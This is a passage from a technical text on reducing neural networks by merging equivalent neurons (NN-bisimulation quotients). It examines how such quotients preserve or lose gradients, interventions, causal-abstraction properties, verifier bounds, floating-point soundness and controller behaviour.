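At some points ReLU has no derivative, and software uses a fixed value instead. The computed gradients still agree there, as one can see from backpropagation, which works backwards from the output. Let g(s) be the derivative of the output with respect to the value of neuron s, and let z(s′) be the sum to which neuron s′ in the next layer applies its activation function. Then

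g(s) = Σ W(s, s′) · A′(z(s′)) · g(s′)

If we sum this over the members of a class C, the weights into each s′ sum to PreSum(C, s′). Members of one class in the next layer have the same pre-sum and the same z, so only the sum of their derivatives matters. The quotient's backward pass computes these sums. In the example, the derivative of y is 0 for a, 4 for b and 4 for p. An input neuron is alone in its class, so its sum is the derivative itself.

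A user who keeps the partition can also find the value of every original neuron, because it equals the value of its class. Proving that q never exceeds some limit proves the same for d. The original weights cannot be recovered, because (1, 3) and (2, 2) have both become 4.

### Changing one neuron

To find out what a neuron does, researchers often set it to a chosen value and let the rest of the network run as usual. This is called an intervention. Suppose we set b to 0 on the input (0.9, 0.4), where a = 0.5 and e = 0.4:

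c = ReLU(0.5 + 0 − 0.4) = 0.1

d = ReLU(1 + 0 − 0.4) = 0.6

y = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

No value of p gives this result, because setting p to t makes the quotient output ReLU(4t − 0.4), which is never negative. Setting a to 0 instead gives c = 1.1, d = 0.6 and y = 1.6, the same output as with no intervention. So a and b are equal on every input but have very different effects when changed alone. The quotient can't represent this difference because it has only p.

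Setting every neuron in a class to the same value has the same effect on the output as setting the merged neuron to that value in the reduced network. This gives every member of the class the same constant activation function. The members still satisfy all three conditions, and the weights are unchanged, so the partition is an NN-bisimulation of the altered network. The quotient of the altered network is the old quotient with the merged neuron set to that value, and Prabhakar's theorem applies to these two networks. For example, setting a and b to 0 gives y = 0, as does setting p to 0.

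The theory of causal abstraction describes this situation in general terms. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes it from the others. A network is a causal model with one variable per neuron. A simpler model is an exact transformation of a detailed one if two procedures always give the same result:

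- Intervene in the detailed model, then translate the resulting values.
- Translate the intervention, then carry it out in the simpler model.

This must hold for every intervention that has a translation. For a quotient, we can translate values only when the members of each class agree, and we translate only interventions that set all members of a class to the same value. With these choices, the argument above shows that the quotient is an exact transformation of the original.

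Geiger and colleagues also define a stricter notion, constructive abstraction, in which the translation of values determines which interventions have a counterpart. An intervention has one only if every assignment compatible with it has a translation. Setting a and b to 0 does not qualify, because it is compatible with assignments in which c and d differ. Only interventions that set every merged class would qualify, which is too restrictive to be useful here.

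Translating a class into its average would give wrong results, although it would cover all assignments. The settings (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) for a and b have the same average, yet on the input above they give y = −0.4 and y = 0.6. Averages do work in a linear example from *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), where a matrix whose columns all have the same sum maps variables X₁, …, Xₙ to Y₁, …, Yₘ, plus some noise. The average of the Ys then depends on the Xs only through their average, so one can set all the Xs to any values, equal or not, and the simpler model still gives the right average. Equal column sums are equal post-sums, so this is the same merger by sums that fails for ReLU.

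A simplified model normally loses some interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups, where the simpler model records only each group's total vote. That model can predict the effect of an advertisement, but it has no clear counterpart for changing one person's vote. According to *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), every nontrivial abstraction has interventions like this.

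The loss matters if a reduced network is meant to explain the original. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tests compressed networks with interchange interventions, which give a neuron the value it has on a different input. The test intervenes only on neurons that the compressed network keeps. An exact quotient can fail it. Suppose the quotient keeps b to represent the class {a, b}. If we run both networks on (0.9, 0.4) but set b to 0, its value on (0.4, 0.9), the original outputs −0.4 and the quotient outputs 0. If we also set a to its value on (0.4, 0.9), the two networks agree, because a and b are equal on every input.

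### Further training

The quotient does not preserve gradients with respect to single weights, so training takes it in a different direction. Take two copies of a neuron with different outgoing weights:

y = u₁ · ReLU(w₁x) + u₂ · ReLU(w₂x)

with w₁ = w₂ = 1, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 2. The quotient computes y = U · ReLU(wx) with w = 1 and U = 3. At x = 1 both output 3. Suppose the target is 2, the loss is (y − 2)²/2, and we take one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1:

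| network | weight | before | gradient | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | w₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| original | w₂ | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| original | u₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| original | u₂ | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| quotient | w | 1 | 3 | 0.7 |
| quotient | U | 3 | 1 | 2.9 |

The original network now outputs 2.33 and the quotient outputs 2.03. The two copies are no longer identical because w₁ and w₂ differ, so the old partition is no longer an NN-bisimulation.

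If both outgoing weights were 1.5, the copies would stay identical, but the original would output 2.38 after the step. Training the quotient with half the learning rate for w and twice the rate for U would reproduce this. With unequal outgoing weights, no learning rates can keep the two networks equivalent, because a single neuron can't reproduce two neurons that are no longer identical. Retraining the original and computing a new quotient is therefore safer.

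### Bounds that improve without any change in the function

Besides reducing the number of neurons, merging can tighten a verifier's bounds. If two copies z₁ and z₂ of a neuron have values between 0 and 1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1, they cancel exactly in the quotient, but interval arithmetic on the original network gives [−1, 1] for z₁ − z₂. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call this weakness of interval arithmetic the dependency problem.

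In the larger example, suppose both inputs range from 0 to 1. On the original network, interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] for both c and d, and therefore [−4, 8] for y = 2c − d. On the quotient, it gives [0, 4] for both q and y, which is the exact range of y. It can therefore prove y ≤ 5 on the quotient but not on the original.

With a monotone activation function, such as ReLU or tanh, merging never makes these bounds worse. If the values of all neurons in a class lie in an interval I, the class contributes Σ (w · I) to the next neuron in the original network and (Σ w) · I in the quotient, where w runs over the weights from that class. The second interval always lies inside the first, and the two are equal if the weights all have the same sign. Merging therefore tightens the bounds only when weights of opposite sign cancel.

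Linear relaxations reduce the dependency problem but don't remove it. Suppose z₁ = z₂ = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1. The ReLU relaxation described earlier bounds z₁ from above by (x + 1)/2 and z₂ from below by αx, with α between 0 and 1. The upper bound on z₁ − z₂ is then 1 − α at x = 1 and α at x = −1. Even the best slope, α = 1/2, gives a bound of 1/2, although z₁ − z₂ is always 0.

Other bounds can get worse. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studies certifiers that limit how fast the output can change by using the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Take

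y = ReLU(10x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₂)

The product of the norms is 10 · √5 ≈ 22.4. Merging the four copies gives the second layer weights of 1 and 4, and the product becomes 10 · √17 ≈ 41.2. A certifier that used this product would guarantee a robustness radius about half as large, although merging does not change the true radius.

### Rounding

The equivalence theorem is about real numbers, but computers round. Suppose two copies z₁ and z₂ and a third neuron u all have the value 1, and the output is

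2²⁴z₁ + u − 2²⁴z₂

The exact result is 1. Single precision cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴, so a program that adds from left to right outputs 0. Building the quotient combines the two large weights into 0, so the quotient outputs 1. A proof on the quotient that the output is at least 0.5 would therefore hold for the mathematical network but not for the program.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact output, and practically sound if it correctly bounds the output the deployed network computes. They prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed network. With a different order, it can miss possible outputs. A quotient changes the order because it adds weights before the network runs. So a verifier that handles rounding perfectly for the quotient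 may still prove nothing about the original network as deployed.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that refuted the robustness claims of a complete verifier. Murray's measurements suggest that the errors are usually tiny in practice. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers in single precision, a search found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people normally use, it found none for test images.

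Certificates can fail for a network designed to break them. Murray added 10⁶ to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST classifier and adjusted the output biases to cancel the effect. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier, which assumes exact arithmetic, still certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found an image within that radius that the network classified differently.

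Murray separately calculates how far rounding can move the outputs and requires that much extra margin. The same method can extend a proof about a quotient to the deployed original. If rounding changes the original's output by at most η on the region of interest, then proving y ≤ c − η for the exact quotient proves y ≤ c for the deployed network. The proof must also allow for any rounding of the merged weights when the computer stores them. Murray's theory covers ReLU but not the sigmoid or tanh, because computing those functions itself involves rounding. Deploying the quotient is simpler, but the proof must then allow for the quotient's own rounding in the same way.

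### What takes the place of temporal logic

Two states of a Markov chain are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same PCTL formulas. A feedforward network has no time steps, so the natural counterparts of these formulas are statements of the form "no input in P has an output in Q". The quotient satisfies the same statements of this form as the original network. Conversely, two networks that satisfy the same statements compute the same function. If f(x) and g(x) differed for some x, the statement with P = {x} and Q = {f(x)} would be false for f and true for g.

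But these statements match functional equivalence, which relates more networks than NN-bisimulation does. The difference shows up under intervention. These two neurons, from an earlier example, are equal on every input:

r = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1 )

r′ = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ + 1) − ReLU(x₂) − 2 )

Let the output be r + r′, which equals 2r. If we set the neuron ReLU(x₁) to 5 on the input (0, 0), r becomes 4 and r′ stays at 0. The original network then outputs 4 and the smaller one outputs 8, although the changed neuron was never merged with another. NN-bisimulation does not merge r and r′. Its stricter condition is easy to check, and it also ensures that the quotient predicts the effect of every intervention on whole classes.

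If each class has a single activation function and it is invertible, as tanh is, a partition is an NN-bisimulation exactly when the neurons in each class stay equal under every intervention that sets whole classes to common values. This follows from the partial converse proved earlier for one layer. A logic that matches NN-bisimulation as PCTL matches probabilistic bisimulation would therefore have to describe inputs, outputs and interventions on hidden neurons.

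When a network runs repeatedly as a controller, there are time steps again. If the original controls one copy of a physical system and the quotient controls another, and both copies are in the same state, the two networks choose the same action, so the next states are also the same. By induction, the whole sequence of states is identical, and any temporal formula about it has the same truth value. If the system responds at random, both controllers produce the same probabilities, so PCTL formulas about its states are also preserved. In floating point, the actions may differ slightly, and the feedback loop can amplify the difference, as it does for approximate controllers.

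A recurrent network feeds some of its own values back in at the next step. Here is one with two such neurons:

h₁ ← ReLU(0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + x)

h₂ ← ReLU(h₂ + x)

The neurons h₁ and h₂ both have pre-sum 1 from the class {h₁, h₂}, so the quotient is h ← ReLU(h + x). It is correct if h₁ and h₂ start equal, for example at 0. If they start at 1 and 0 and the first input is 0, they become 0.5 and 0, and no single value describes both. Exact lumpability places the same restriction on the starting distribution of a Markov chain. The partition also has to be the same before and after each step. Because the connections form cycles, finding it requires the repeated splitting used for Markov chains.

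### Exact, approximate and over-approximating reductions

A δ-quotient keeps many of the same properties up to an error. If its outputs are within ε of the original's throughout a region, and one class leads all others by more than 2ε in the quotient's outputs, the original chooses the same class. Close outputs don't guarantee close gradients. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.01) never differ by more than 0.01, but at x = 0.005 their slopes are 1 and 0.

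The layer-by-layer error bound also covers interventions that set all neurons in a class to the same value, as long as the neurons' values stay within the bound's size limit. The δ-quotient is then an approximate causal abstraction. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) takes the view that scientific models are generally abstractions of this kind. Asiaee bounds the probability that the two networks disagree under random interventions. If the original's chosen output class always leads by at least γ, this probability is at most 4D/γ², where D is the expected squared difference between the networks' output vectors. With γ = 1 and D = 0.01, it is at most 4%.

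An over-approximating network guarantees less about internal behaviour. If it replaces a neuron with an interval, the interval covers only values that permitted inputs can produce, so an intervention in an earlier layer can push the neuron's value outside it.

| property of the original | exact quotient | δ-quotient | over-approximating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| output range | same | same up to the error bound | contained in the reduced network's range |
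| robustness radius | same | lower bound, if the margin exceeds twice the error bound | lower bound |
| counterexamples | always genuine | may be spurious | may be spurious |
| gradient with respect to the input | same | can differ greatly | no guarantee |
| values of hidden neurons | equal to the class value | within the error bound | at best an interval or a one-sided bound |
| effect of setting a whole class to one value | same | within the error bound | no general guarantee |
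| effect of changing one merged neuron | lost | lost | lost |
| weight gradients and further training | lost | lost | lost |
| outputs in floating point | need a separate rounding bound | need a separate rounding bound | need a separate rounding bound |
| behaviour as a controller | same at every step | error may grow with time | covered while the states stay in the region for which the reduction is valid |
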